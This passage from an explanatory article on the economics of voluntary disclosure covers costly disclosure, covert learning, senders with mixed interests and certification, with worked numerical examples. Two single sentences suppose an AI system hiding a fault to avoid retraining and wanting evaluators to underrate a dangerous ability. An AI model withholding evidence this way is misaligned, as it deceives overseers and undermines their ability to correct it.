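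A 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak, which Rappoport cites, found that jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence, a pattern known as the "CSI effect" after the television series. On Rappoport's account, such jurors expect the prosecutor to have more evidence, so they infer more from its absence. A prosecutor should therefore prefer jurors who expect little evidence.

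The theorem also covers doubts about the sender's honesty. If some senders always show everything they have, a receiver who thinks these honest senders are more common will suspect less withholding, which benefits strategic senders. According to Jiang, Dziuda found in 2011 that strategic senders may then include some unfavorable evidence to look honest. Admitting a few weaknesses is therefore weak evidence that a sender has disclosed everything.

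### What if the sender chooses whether to learn?

So far, chance has determined whether the sender has evidence. But the sender often decides whether to look for it, so a sender who says "I don't know" may have chosen not to find out. In an early model from 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite let the sender choose either to learn everything and be able to prove it, or to learn nothing.

Suppose that learning is free and secret, that the type is again uniform between 0 and 1, and that the receiver guesses g after silence. A sender who stays ignorant gets g, while one who learns can show any type above g and hide the rest, which gives (1 + g²)/2 on average. This exceeds g whenever g is below 1, so the sender always learns. The receiver can work this out, so p is effectively 1 and unraveling is complete. If the receiver instead assumed that a silent sender was ignorant and guessed 1/2,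 the sender would still learn and would average 5/8.

A law that forces the sender to publish whatever it learns can discourage it from learning anything. Silence then means the sender has learned nothing, so the receiver guesses 1/2. Because the sender can't hide what it finds, learning also gives 1/2 on average, so even a tiny cost of learning makes it better to stay ignorant. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, studied the less extreme case of firms that risk detection and a fine for withholding results. Stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also discouraged firms from looking for information, so the best policy in their model can leave some selective reporting in place. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds a similar problem when the sender's investigation is visible. If evidence is costly, the sender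 can in effect commit to learning less. This also holds when the investigation sometimes fails, as in Dye's setting.

#### Secret tests that can fail

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model a sender who secretly picks one of several tests, each with some chance of giving no result. Their example is a doctoral student who may submit a paper to a journal before looking for a job. An employer who hears nothing about the paper cannot tell whether the journal rejected it, has not replied or never received it.

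Suppose the sender can choose between two tests, one that works with probability 0.5 and one that works with probability 0.75. Either test, if it works, reveals the exact type. If the receiver expects the less reliable test, it guesses 0.41 after silence. The sender can then secretly switch to the more reliable test, which produces good evidence more often, and raise its average payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. If the receiver expects the more reliable test, it guesses 1/3 after silence, and switching to the less reliable one would reduce the sender's average payoff to 0.44. So the sender uses the more reliable test.

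DeMarzo and colleagues proved the general rule that the sender chooses the test and disclosure policy that make the average silent type as low as possible. They call this the minimum principle and regard it as a broad generalization of unraveling. Under this rule, senders prefer reliable tests, but not necessarily detailed ones. The receiver's guess after silence depends only on which results the sender hides, so a test that certifies a type as above the threshold does as well for the sender as one that measures it exactly. If pass/fail tests are cheaper or less likely to fail, senders will use those and set the pass mark below the most informative level.

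#### Secret learning without limits

In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the sender can secretly run any investigation at no cost, including one that always gives a result, but may be limited in what it can prove. The paper's main example can be retold as a sale in which the seller and the buyer both start out thinking a product has a 25% chance of being good. The seller can obtain a certificate only if its investigation raises that chance to 50% or more. The buyer's order is worth 0 to the seller if the buyer puts the chance below 40%, 1 if the buyer puts it at 40% or more but below 80%, and 3 if the buyer puts it at 80% or more.

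If the buyer could watch the investigation, the seller would choose one that ended at either 0% or 80%. It would reach 80% with probability 0.25/0.8, or 31%, and the seller would earn 0.94 on average. This plan fails when the investigation is secret. If the buyer took a certificate to mean 80%, the seller would run a weaker investigation that only just qualified for the certificate and did so more often. The buyer therefore reads each message as the lowest value consistent with it, which is 50% for the certificate and 0% for silence. The seller does best with an investigation that ends at exactly one of those two values, each half of the time, so the buyer's readings are correct and the seller earns 0.5.

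Suppose the seller can prove something that would earn it more than the buyer's starting belief does, even if the buyer reads the proof as skeptically as possible. Escudé proved that in every equilibrium the buyer is then maximally skeptical about the messages the seller uses, and learns everything the seller has discovered. But the seller may not have discovered much. In the example, half of the certified products are bad, and the seller does not know which. In an earlier version of the paper, *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), the seller influences the buyer only by remaining "selectively ignorant". A demanding standard of proof solves this problem. If the only available certificate requires certainty that the product is good, the seller investigates until it knows the truth, and the buyer learns it too.

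The three approaches differ in how much control the sender has over its own ignorance:

| Model | How the sender gets evidence | Why a sender may be silent | Guess after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye; Jung and Kwon | By chance, with probability p | It has no evidence, or is hiding it | Above the worst type |
| DeMarzo and colleagues | By secretly choosing a test that can fail | The test failed, or it is hiding the result | The lowest average that any available test allows |
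| Escudé | By secretly choosing any investigation, at no cost | It found the worst result consistent with silence | The worst result consistent with silence |

The last row assumes that the seller can prove good enough news, as described above. Escudé's model also assumes only two possible states, such as a good and a bad product, and a sender who never loses by raising the receiver's belief that the state is good. Its result differs from Dye's because the sender can make sure of having evidence. If the receiver gave silence the benefit of the doubt, the sender would secretly switch to an investigation that never failed and hide the bad results. The benefit of the doubt can therefore last only where some failures are beyond the sender's control.

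The possibility of proof can hurt the sender. In another of Escudé's examples, the starting probability is 50%, and a middling belief is worth 2 to the sender. If nothing can be proved, the sender learns nothing and earns 2. If it becomes possible to prove a probability of at least 90%, the receiver expects the sender to try and takes silence as a sign that it failed. The sender reaches 90% with probability 5/9, earning 3 if it does and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.67. It would rather promise not to investigate, but the receiver can't check the promise.

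Secrecy can distort what the sender does as well as what it learns. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, give the example of a manager who secretly chooses between a project that is certain to yield 4 and one that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. The manager wants observers to expect a high yield, and may or may not obtain proof of the result before they form their view. If observers expected the safe project, they would take silence to mean 4, so the manager would choose the risky project, show a 6 and hide a 0. Observers foresee this, and when the chance of obtaining proof is at most one half, the manager chooses the risky project in the only equilibrium, for an average yield of 3. A manager who could never disclose anything would gain nothing by choosing the risky project, and could choose the safe one and get 4.

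## What if disclosure is costly?

A sender may stay silent even when everyone knows it has evidence, if disclosing the evidence would cost more than the sender would gain. Jovanovic (1982) studied this in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* for sellers who know the quality of their products, and Verrecchia (1983) studied it for a manager who has information about a company's value.

In the simplest version the type is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and showing it costs the sender c, whatever the type. If all types below t stay silent, the receiver guesses t/2 after silence. A sender at the threshold is again indifferent, so

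t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

A cost of 0.1 keeps the lowest fifth of types silent. A cost of 0.5 or more silences everyone, because even the best type could raise the guess only from 0.5 to 1. For other distributions, Smith replaces t/2 with the average of the types below t. Nobody discloses once the cost reaches the gap between the best type and the average type.

Unraveling begins as usual but stops partway. If disclosure costs 0.1 and everyone is silent, the guess is 0.5, so types above 0.6 disclose. The guess about those still silent then falls to 0.3, so types above 0.4 disclose. The threshold continues to fall, to 0.3, then 0.25, and settles at 0.2. At that point, the best silent type would gain 0.1 by separating from the others, which equals the cost of disclosure.

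In this equilibrium, the receiver guesses 0.1 after silence, which is the true average of the silent senders. That is well below the average type of 0.5 but above the worst type of 0. Half of the silent senders are better than the guess, but disclosure would cost them more than they would gain. A sender of type 0.15, for example, stays silent because it would have to pay 0.1 to raise the guess by 0.05. By contrast, when senders can stay silent because the receiver is unsure whether they have evidence, every sender who hides evidence gets a guess higher than its true type.

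Suppose the receiver instead commits to guessing 0 after silence. Types between 0.1 and 0.2 now disclose, but types below 0.1 still do not, because disclosure costs 0.1 and would raise the receiver's guess by less than that. The commitment halves the receiver's average squared error, from 0.00067 to 0.00033. It did not reduce the error when some senders had no evidence, but here the guess of 0 is never off by more than 0.1. Senders bear the expense, as the share who pay to disclose rises from 80% to 90%.

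### What does disclosure cost?

A certification or audit fee is close to the flat cost in the model, since the sender pays it whatever the result. Other costs depend on what the evidence shows or on who discloses it.

In the survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) considers the cost of giving away business secrets the most compelling reason for companies to withhold information. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's cash flows. Whether disclosing good news has this effect depends on how rivals respond. Smith explains that a company that has found a cheaper way to produce can announce it safely, because rivals will expect tougher competition and produce less, so this kind of news unravels. News of strong demand for a product that rivals also sell would lead them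 to produce more, so it tends to stay hidden. Smith also describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a company may disclose only middling news, because very good news would provoke another party into an action that harms the company.

Companies behave as if some details were costly to reveal. They redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times. Cheynel and Liu-Watts estimated the cost of disclosure from managers' earnings forecasts. They found a positive cost for about a fifth of the firms that made any forecast. Among those firms, the median cost was about 2% of the previous year's assets.

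Secrets also lose value as they age, which lowers the cost of disclosing them. In the uniform example, if the cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, so worse news comes out later. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper, Zhu connects this to studies of delays in reporting accounting numbers.

Loss of privacy is a disclosure cost that varies from person to person. A job applicant may dislike handing over medical records even if they show good health. An employer does not know how strong that dislike is, so it cannot tell whether an applicant who declines is ill or just values privacy.

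### Costs that fall on bad news or on good news

Disclosing some evidence can lead to a penalty. A restaurant that reveals a hygiene violation may be fined, and an AI system that admits a fault may be retrained. Such a penalty has a different effect from a flat fee for disclosure, as these examples with uniform types show.

| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent | Guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
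| Flat fee of 0.1 | Types below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Penalty of 0.1 on types below 0.5 | Types below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flat fee of 0.6 | Everyone | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.6 on types below 0.5 | Types below 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40% of the type's value | Nobody, except perhaps type 0 | 0 |

When the cost is small, the fee and the penalty lead to the same disclosure threshold, although senders with good news don't pay the penalty. When the cost is large, no one discloses under the fee, so the receiver learns nothing from silence. Under the penalty, types above 0.5 can still disclose without paying, so the receiver can infer from silence that the news is bad, but not how bad. Even if the receiver assumes the worst and guesses 0, a sender of type 0.4 will stay silent, because disclosing and paying the penalty would leave it with −0.2.

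The law can also penalize silence about bad news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of lawsuits over withheld bad news crowds out disclosures of good news. The uniform example gives one reason. Let disclosure cost 0.1, and let heavy fines force all types below 0.2 to disclose. A silent sender must then be at least 0.2, which raises the receiver's estimate of silent senders, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A fifth of senders are silent either way, but the fines change which fifth, from types below 0.2 to types between 0.2 and 0.4. Marinovic and Varas still think that stricter liability may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary.

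In the last row of the table, the cost of disclosing is proportional to value, so it falls mainly on good news. It averages 0.2. A flat fee of 0.2 would keep the lowest 40% of types from disclosing, but the proportional cost shrinks along with the gain from disclosing, so it doesn't stop the unraveling.

### A single model with random costs

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, brought these cases into one model. The sender knows both its type and its own cost of disclosure, and the receiver knows only how likely each combination is. A sender stays silent if its type minus its cost is below g, the receiver's guess after silence. The guess must in turn be correct on average:

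g = the average type among senders whose type is below g + cost.

If the cost is always c, the uniform example gives g = (g + c)/2, so g = c and the threshold is 2c, as before. If the cost is instead zero with probability p and prohibitive otherwise, senders with a prohibitive cost always stay silent, just like senders who have no evidence, so the equation becomes the one for the evidence-probability model.

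The model also covers cases between these two. Suppose the cost is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, which still averages 0.1. Solving the equation gives a guess of 0.14. Senders with no cost disclose any type above 0.14, while the others disclose only types above 0.34. A sender of type 0.3 may therefore stay silent while another discloses a type of 0.15. Silence is also more common, at 24% rather than 20%, because the receiver cannot tell bad news from a high cost and so guesses a higher type when a sender is silent.

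Bertomeu and colleagues used this feature to explain why companies so often volunteer bad news. In 19,060 yearly observations of US companies, managers' earnings forecasts ranged widely above and below analysts' expectations. The estimated cost averaged nearly three times the spread in managers' own expectations, and it varied by even more than that. Under the normal distribution that the economists assumed, about a third of companies would have a negative cost, meaning that they would gain by disclosing even if it did nothing for the share price. "Cost" here includes anything that makes a manager more or less willing to forecast, so the estimates do not show which motive is at work. They also depend on the assumption that the cost is unrelated to the news. When the economists dropped that assumption, they could no longer determine the size of the cost from the data, but they could rule out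 costs that are much higher for bad news than for good.

### Can everyone disclose despite the cost?

Bertomeu and colleagues proved that full disclosure can be an equilibrium if and only if, with probability 1, the sender's type minus its disclosure cost is no lower than the worst type. The most skeptical response to silence is to guess that the sender is the worst type. That guess is enough to make every sender disclose, unless disclosing would leave some of them with less than the worst type's value, in which case no amount of skepticism will make those senders disclose. With types from 0 to 1, a flat fee or a penalty on bad news fails the condition because it leaves senders near 0 with less than 0. A cost of 40% of the type's value meets it because every sender keeps the other 60%.

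Passing the test does not guarantee that everyone will disclose. If the proportional cost rises to 60%, for example, there are two equilibria. In the first, the receiver guesses 0 after silence, and every type above 0 discloses and keeps 40% of its value. In the second, the receiver guesses 0.5 after silence, and nobody discloses because even the best type would keep only 0.4. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the first equilibrium is fragile, using a test that Joseph Farrell devised for cheap talk. A silent sender could ask the receiver to guess 0.5 instead of 0. Every type would gain from that guess, so every type would make the request. The average type making it would then be 0.5, which gives the receiver good reason to agree. More generally, they prove that full disclosure fails Farrell's test whenever there is another equilibrium in which some senders stay silent.

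The outcome can change if there is no worst type. In the uniform example, the gain from disclosing shrinks as the threshold falls, until it no longer covers the fee. Bertomeu and colleagues give a contrasting example with the Laplace distribution, which has no lower limit and makes extreme types more common than the normal distribution does. In the lower half of their example, the types below any threshold average exactly 1 less than the threshold. The best silent type there can always gain 1 by disclosing, before the fee, so everyone discloses if the flat fee is 0.9.

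The reverse holds in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026), where senders can pay to certify how recent their information is. A day's difference in age matters a lot for fresh information but hardly at all for very old information. So if information can be arbitrarily old, any positive fee leaves some senders silent.

Raising the cost of disclosure can lead more companies to disclose. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu assume that investors can misread what a company discloses. Because investors know their reading is imprecise, they partly judge each discloser by the average of all disclosers, which makes the weakest one look better than it is. If the cost is small enough, this advantage exceeds the cost and every company discloses. At higher costs, there are two equilibria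 in which some companies stay silent. In the one with more disclosure, raising the cost makes even more companies disclose, because the gain from disclosing has to rise to match the cost, and that gain is largest when only companies with terrible news stay silent.

### Is the disclosure worth its cost?

With the flat fee of 0.1, the receiver's guesses still average 0.5 whether or not senders disclose, because they are right on average. If nobody could disclose, senders would therefore average 0.5. When they can, 80% of them pay the fee, and their average falls to 0.42. Only types above 0.6 do better than they would if everyone stayed silent. The others who disclose do so because disclosure by other senders makes silence look bad. Smith notes that a company would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. Verrecchia regards this as an unsolved problem for the theory, which does not explain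 why companies leave the choice to managers.

Jovanovic reached a similar conclusion for society as a whole. In the model, sellers disclose more than is socially optimal. The government should therefore subsidize sales without disclosure, and the model does not support mandatory disclosure laws. Jovanovic cautioned that this seems to depend on the model's special features, especially its assumption that sellers cannot lie. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, explains the reasoning. In the early models, each consumer buys one unit whatever the seller reveals. Disclosure changes the price but not the amount sold, so it only moves money between buyers and sellers, and whatever they spend on it is wasted.

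The argument is strongest for certification fees. If a company instead loses sales by revealing a secret, its rivals may gain, so society may lose less than the company does.

In an extreme case from *Random Disclosure Costs*, all the information comes out, but some senders end up with nothing. Senders can publicly spend money without proving anything. A sender of type 0.05 who cannot afford the fee of 0.1 spends 0.05, and the receiver takes the amount spent as the type. No sender gains by spending more, because the extra spending cancels the higher guess. Bertomeu and colleagues showed that an equilibrium like this always exists in their model, even when some senders have no evidence. Those senders spend an amount equal to the average type to show that they are not hiding anything, which uses up all they gain from being believed.

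Disclosure is more useful when consumers adjust how much they buy. Celik studied a monopolist whose customer buys more if the quality seems higher. Suppose the first unit is worth 1 to the customer at the lowest quality and 2 at the highest, the value of further units falls at a rate of 1 per unit, and disclosure costs 0.05. By Celik's formulas, the seller discloses any quality above 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Total welfare would be highest if it disclosed only above 0.73, so the seller still discloses too much, but some disclosure now raises welfare.

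Celik also found two situations in which sellers may disclose too little. In one, some products are so poor that an informed customer would not buy them at any price. In the other, the customer initially believes that the lowest quality is quite likely. If the seller stays silent, the customer then thinks so badly of the product that they buy far too little of it, or none, even when it is worth buying. The seller ignores the customer's share of that loss when deciding whether to pay for disclosure.

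## What if there is no clear worst case?

To assume the worst about a silent sender, the receiver has to know which guess the sender would like least, and that isn't always clear. An owner talking to a property valuer, for example, may want a high valuation for a sale or a low one for tax. Suppose that types are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that every sender has evidence, and that showing it is free. Half of the senders of each type want a high guess and half want a low one, and the receiver cannot tell which a given sender wants.

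If the receiver guesses 1/2 after silence, senders who want a high guess hide types below 1/2, and senders who want a low guess hide types above it. The silent types then cover the whole range evenly, so their average is 1/2 and the guess is correct. Half of all senders stay silent, and further reasoning does not lower that share. Because silence reveals nothing about the type, even a naive receiver guesses correctly.

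Assuming the worst makes the receiver's guesses less accurate here. If the receiver guesses 0 after silence, every sender who wants a high guess discloses, but every sender who wants a low guess stays silent to get the lowest possible guess. Half of the senders are still silent, and the receiver's average squared error rises from 1/24 to 1/6. That is twice the error of a receiver who ignores all evidence and always guesses 1/2.

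The mix need not be even. Let λ be the share of senders who want a high guess, and g the guess after silence. The guess is right on average when the silent types below it and those above it balance, which requires

λg² = (1 − λ)(1 − g)².

The share of senders who stay silent is then the square root of λ(1 − λ).

| Share who want a high guess | Guess after silence | Senders who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
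| 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.33 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | None, except perhaps type 0 |

If one sender in a hundred wants a low guess instead of a high one, a tenth of senders stay silent. One sender in a hundred without evidence had almost exactly the same effect in Dye's model. Disclosure unravels in either direction as long as the receiver knows which one senders prefer. If every sender wanted a low guess, as an AI system might when someone tests it for a dangerous ability, the receiver would assume that a silent sender was the highest type, 1, and disclosure would spread from the lowest types upward.

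*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) adds costs to a model of this kind. With an even mix and a disclosure fee of 0.1, senders who want a high guess disclose only types above 0.6, and those who want a low guess disclose only types below 0.4. The share of senders who stay silent rises to 60%. A penalty of 0.1 for hiding evidence, used instead of the fee, lowers that share to 40%. The penalty pushes both groups to disclose, whereas a skeptical guess pushes one group to disclose and gives the other a reason to hide.

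The fee also discourages disclosure more if the receiver will hear from another source. A sender of type 0.6 who wants a high guess expects the other information to pull the receiver's guess up from 0.5 toward the truth, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. The same is true of a sender of type 0.4 who wants a low guess, because it expects the guess to be pulled down. In the version where the receiver knows each sender's bias, Kartik and colleagues found that adding a second sender can leave the receiver worse off, even if the two have opposite interests.

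### What do senders of unknown leaning hide?

In the uniform example, senders want the guess to go as far as possible in one direction. Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, also considered senders with more moderate aims. Gao proved that full disclosure cannot occur if some senders on each side want a more extreme action than any evidence would lead the receiver to take. What senders hide depends on how much they care about the truth.

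Suppose the evidence lies between −1 and 1, and readers guess 0 when a newspaper prints nothing. The newspaper wants them to guess 0.2 higher than the evidence warrants, whatever the evidence is. It hides evidence between −0.4 and 0 and prints everything else. Printing a finding of −0.3 would leave readers 0.2 below where the newspaper wants them, while silence leaves them only 0.1 above. The newspaper prints a finding of −0.6 because silence would leave readers 0.4 above where it wants them, while printing leaves them only 0.2 below.

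A lobbyist who wants the guess to be 0.2 whatever the evidence shows does almost the opposite. The lobbyist shows only evidence between 0 and 0.4, and hides even strong evidence for the favored side because it would push the receiver's guess past 0.2. Newspapers with different leanings all report the big stories but omit different small ones. Wider differences between newspapers reduce disclosure, while wider differences between lobbyists increase it, because only a lobbyist who wants an extreme outcome will report extreme news.

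Senders may also hide evidence to avoid looking partisan. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models agents who all value a reputation for being unbiased, though only some share the principal's preferences. This concern for reputation leads agents to withhold some facts they could prove.

Requiring senders to declare their interests can bring out more evidence, but not reliably. In the uniform example, a truthful declaration would bring out all the evidence. Onuchic (2025), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studied an advisor who wants to make a sale and also to steer buyers toward the more profitable products. Whether revealing the advisor's motives leads to more disclosure about the products depends on the curvature of the buyers' demand.

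### What if the sender does not know what the receiver wants?

In *Silence is safest*, Bond and Zeng (2022) reversed the uncertainty by assuming that companies do not know their audience's preferences. This may explain why some companies do not publish details of executive pay or environmental performance. The two economists' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Silence is Safest*, gives the example of a company that knows how variable its cash flows are, but not whether it faces investors who would pay more for high variability or for low.

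This uncertainty stops unraveling only if the company also dislikes risk, because the company can still work out the average price that each type would get. Suppose that half of the investors would pay x for a company of type x and the other half would pay 1 − x. Investors pay 0.4 for a silent company, which is the average of 0.5 less a discount of 0.1 because they dislike buying without knowing the type. Disclosure brings 0.5 on average for every type, so a company that did not mind risk would always disclose.

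For a type near 0 or 1, however, disclosure is a large gamble. If the value of money to the company grows with the square root of the amount, an even chance of 0.1 or 0.9 is worth as much as a certain 0.4. Types below 0.1 and above 0.9 therefore stay silent, and the rest disclose. Investors correctly infer that a silent company is extreme, but they do not know in which direction, so both kinds of investor set the same price. In Bond and Zeng's model, companies disclose less as they become more risk-averse, and they disclose more as their audiences become more risk-averse, because a risk-averse audience pays less for an unknown type.

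### When does a mixture of interests still lead to full disclosure?

Full disclosure can occur even when senders do not all want the highest possible guess. In 1997, Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter gave a more general condition for it, based on what economists now call a *worst-case type*. A message's worst-case type is one that could send the message and that no other type able to send it wants to be mistaken for. If every message, including silence, has such a type, the receiver can attribute each vague message to its worst-case type, and no sender gains by being vague. The skeptical beliefs that Hagenbach and colleagues used for disclosure before a game follow the same principle.

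For a seller who always wants a higher guess, the worst-case type is the lowest one. The lowest type is also the worst case for the sender in the cheap-talk example, who wants the guess to be only 0.05 above the truth. A sender of type 0.5 doesn't want to pass for a 0.9, but no type wants to pass for a lower one. This sender could convey only three vague messages through cheap talk, but would disclose its exact type if it had verifiable evidence.

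When some senders want a high guess and others want a low one, it matters which types want which. In each row of this table, senders are split evenly between the two, and the receiver guesses 0.5 if the sender stays silent.

| Who wants a high guess | Worst-case type for silence | Senders who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Types above 0.5 | 0.5 | None, except perhaps type 0.5 |
| Half of the senders of each type | None | 50% |
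| Types below 0.5 | None | All |

The top row could describe job applicants on a scale from pure practice to pure theory, all of whom want to look more specialized than they are. The worst case is a generalist, in the middle of the scale, because nobody wants to be taken for one. The receiver can therefore treat a silent applicant as a generalist, and everyone else offers proof.

In the bottom row, a type 0.2 would like to pass for a 0.8, and a type 0.8 for a 0.2. Whatever type the receiver infers from silence, some other type would like to be mistaken for it. The middle row, which is the example from the start, has the same problem because the sender's leaning is also private. If the receiver assumes that a silent sender is type 0, that suits every sender who wants a low guess. Gao points out that when sender preferences vary widely enough, no type can serve as the worst case for silence.

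Even when every message has a worst-case type, full disclosure requires senders to have the right evidence. For one class of games, Hagenbach and colleagues proved that a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when each type can prove a statement for which it is itself the worst case. A skeptical receiver who sees that statement then guesses the sender's type correctly.

### What if some types cannot prove who they are?

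In the five-type game, proof of "at least 3" worked as well for type 3 as proof of its exact number. The evidence has to rule out the types that the sender does not want to be taken for, but it can leave the others open. Escudé therefore compares systems of evidence, for a sender who wants to raise the receiver's belief, by which types can separate themselves from all lower ones.

Evidence is *partially verifiable* if, whatever the receiver believes, some types have no message that sets them apart. Suppose the only certificates available in the five-type game are "at least 2" and "at least 4". Types 4 and 5 show the higher certificate and get a guess of 4.5, types 2 and 3 show the lower one and get 2.5, and type 1 has nothing to show. Unraveling separates these three groups but goes no further, because type 5 cannot distinguish itself from type 4. A receiver who applied the skeptical rule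 would guess 4 and 2 for the two certificates, which is too low by half a point on average.

Some evidence can prove that a person has a skill but not that they lack it. A pool player who makes a difficult shot proves a certain level of skill, but a player who misses proves nothing, since a good player can miss on purpose. Such evidence is enough to bring out the skill of players who want to look good, but not of hustlers who want to look weak before a bet, even if the opponent knows what hustlers want. The worst case after a miss is that the player is highly skilled, so an opponent who assumes the worst will treat every beginner as a hustler, and beginners have no evidence they can disclose to prove otherwise.

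Partial verifiability hinders disclosure less when the sender chooses what to learn. In Escudé's model of secret investigation, a seller who can prove good enough news learns only as much as they can convey, so they have no more detailed knowledge to hide.

### What if the receiver has only a few options?

In the five-type game, two types could stay silent when the receiver was limited to whole-number guesses, and many real decisions are coarser still. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer buys one unit if expected quality is at least 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The seller wants only to make the sale.

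If all sellers with quality above 0.2 prove "at least 0.2" and no more, their average quality is 0.6, so the buyer buys, even though half of the products sold are below the buyer's standard. Sellers with quality above 0.6 could prove it, but they would gain nothing because they already have the sale. Sellers below 0.2 cannot prove "at least 0.2". Nobody has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium.

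Full disclosure is an equilibrium too. If the buyer reads "at least 0.2" as exactly 0.2 and refuses to buy, sellers above 0.6 have to prove more to sell, and the others make no sale. There are also equilibria at every point in between. If the buyer gains the quality minus 0.6 from each purchase, three of these equilibria compare as follows.

| What sellers prove to make a sale | Products sold | Buyer's average gain |
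|---|---|---|
| At least 0.6 | 40% | 0.08 |
| At least 0.4 | 60% | 0.06 |
| At least 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

In the last row, the buyer reasons correctly and responds to verifiable evidence, yet does no better than a buyer who never buys anything. The usual proof of unraveling fails here because it requires that the best type in any group gains by leaving it.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, worked out which outcomes are possible when the receiver has a finite number of options. If the outcome assigns one definite action to each type, it is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it passes two tests:

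- Each type of sender does at least as well as it would by proving its exact type.
- Each action is the receiver's best choice, given the types that lead to it.

These tests are easy to pass, and they allow far more concealment than Milgrom's model does. The 80% in the last row is also the most the seller could sell by committing to a disclosure rule before learning the quality. The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion example could not do as well without commitment as with it. There are only two types, guilty and innocent, so a prosecutor who already knew the truth could not add just enough innocent defendants to the pool, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty.

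When a buyer has three options, a seller with a worse product can sell more than one with a better product. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) describe a buyer who buys a product if its expected quality is at least 0.5, and adds an extra if it is at least 0.75. The seller earns 0.6 from the product alone and 1 from the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, sellers with quality between 0.19 and 0.25 make the same statement as those above 0.75, and all of them sell the bundle. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.75 sell only the product. They cannot truthfully make the statement that sells the bundle, because it excludes their quality, and proving their exact quality would not earn them more. The seller earns 0.61 on average, compared with 0.40 under full disclosure, and every average in between is possible in another equilibrium.

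A very flexible receiver can also lead to many equilibria. One example is the monopolist studied by Ali and colleagues, whose buyers gain nothing by proving their values. Under Ali and colleagues' assumptions, almost any pair of payoffs that someone could achieve by committing to an information scheme in advance can also occur in an equilibrium of the disclosure game.

In the example with the standard of 0.6, a small preference for candor would determine which equilibrium to expect. Ali and colleagues apply a test of this kind, which Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry proposed in 2017. It assumes that a sender tells the whole truth unless another message would leave the sender better off. Sellers above 0.6 would then prove their exact quality. The sellers still saying "at least 0.2" would average 0.4, so the buyer would refuse them.

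But sellers may just as easily have a small preference for saying less, and then both equilibria survive. Sellers stay vague if buyers accept vagueness, and give exact proof if buyers insist on it. The theory's premises do not determine which the buyers will do, so the prediction of full disclosure also requires assuming that buyers are skeptical.

### Why might good types stay silent?

So far the receiver has had no information except what the sender shows. In Harbaugh and To's explanation of why good restaurants might not post their grades, diners have also heard about the restaurant from friends, and may take a posted grade as a sign of weakness. For example, suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A restaurant with quality of at least 0.4 can get a certificate, which shows only that it meets this threshold. The chance that a diner has heard good reports equals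 the restaurant's quality, so nine in ten diners have heard good reports about a restaurant of quality 0.9.

Suppose that no restaurant posts its certificate. Diners who have heard good reports guess that a restaurant's quality is 2/3, and the others guess 1/3. A restaurant of quality 0.4 then gets an average guess of 0.47, and one of quality 1 gets 0.67. If diners assume that any restaurant that posts a certificate has only just earned it, they guess 0.4 for that restaurant, so every restaurant does better by not posting.

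These diners apply the skeptical rule to the certificate but not to the empty window. If all certified restaurants posted, diners would again treat an empty window as a bad sign and certified restaurants would do better by posting, so full disclosure is also an equilibrium.

It can also happen that only middling restaurants post their certificates. If the chance of a good report is the cube of a restaurant's quality, so that diners' reports identify the best places more sharply, restaurants with quality between 0.4 and 0.87 post. Those above 0.87 rely on their reputation, although diners who have heard nothing good about them may mistake them for some of the worst.

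Harbaugh and To compared this prediction with how economics faculty at 26 departments in one US state used their titles. All of the faculty had doctorates. At universities with doctoral programs, 5% used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 27% at other universities. On course syllabi, the figures were under 1% and 41%. However, the difference may simply reflect more informal customs at prestigious departments.

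The theory could also explain why, as Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found, top business schools are the least likely to publicize their rankings. Bond and Zeng cite the same finding to support their account, in which silence is a way to avoid risk. Reputation seems the more natural explanation, because applicants presumably agree that a high ranking is good, so a top school has little doubt about what they want.

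Tougher or finer standards can restore disclosure. If the certificate requires a quality of 0.6, the weakest restaurant that qualifies gets at least 0.6 by posting it and 0.53 by staying silent if nobody else posts, so the restaurants won't all stay silent. With two grades, at 0.4 and 0.6, restaurants above 0.6 post the higher grade. Diners then know that a restaurant with an empty window is below 0.6, and even after good reports they would guess only 0.4, so restaurants between 0.4 and 0.6 post as well. Alternatively, the health department can publish the grades itself, so that a good restaurant benefits from its grade without seeming anxious to show it.

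## Do people treat silence as bad news?

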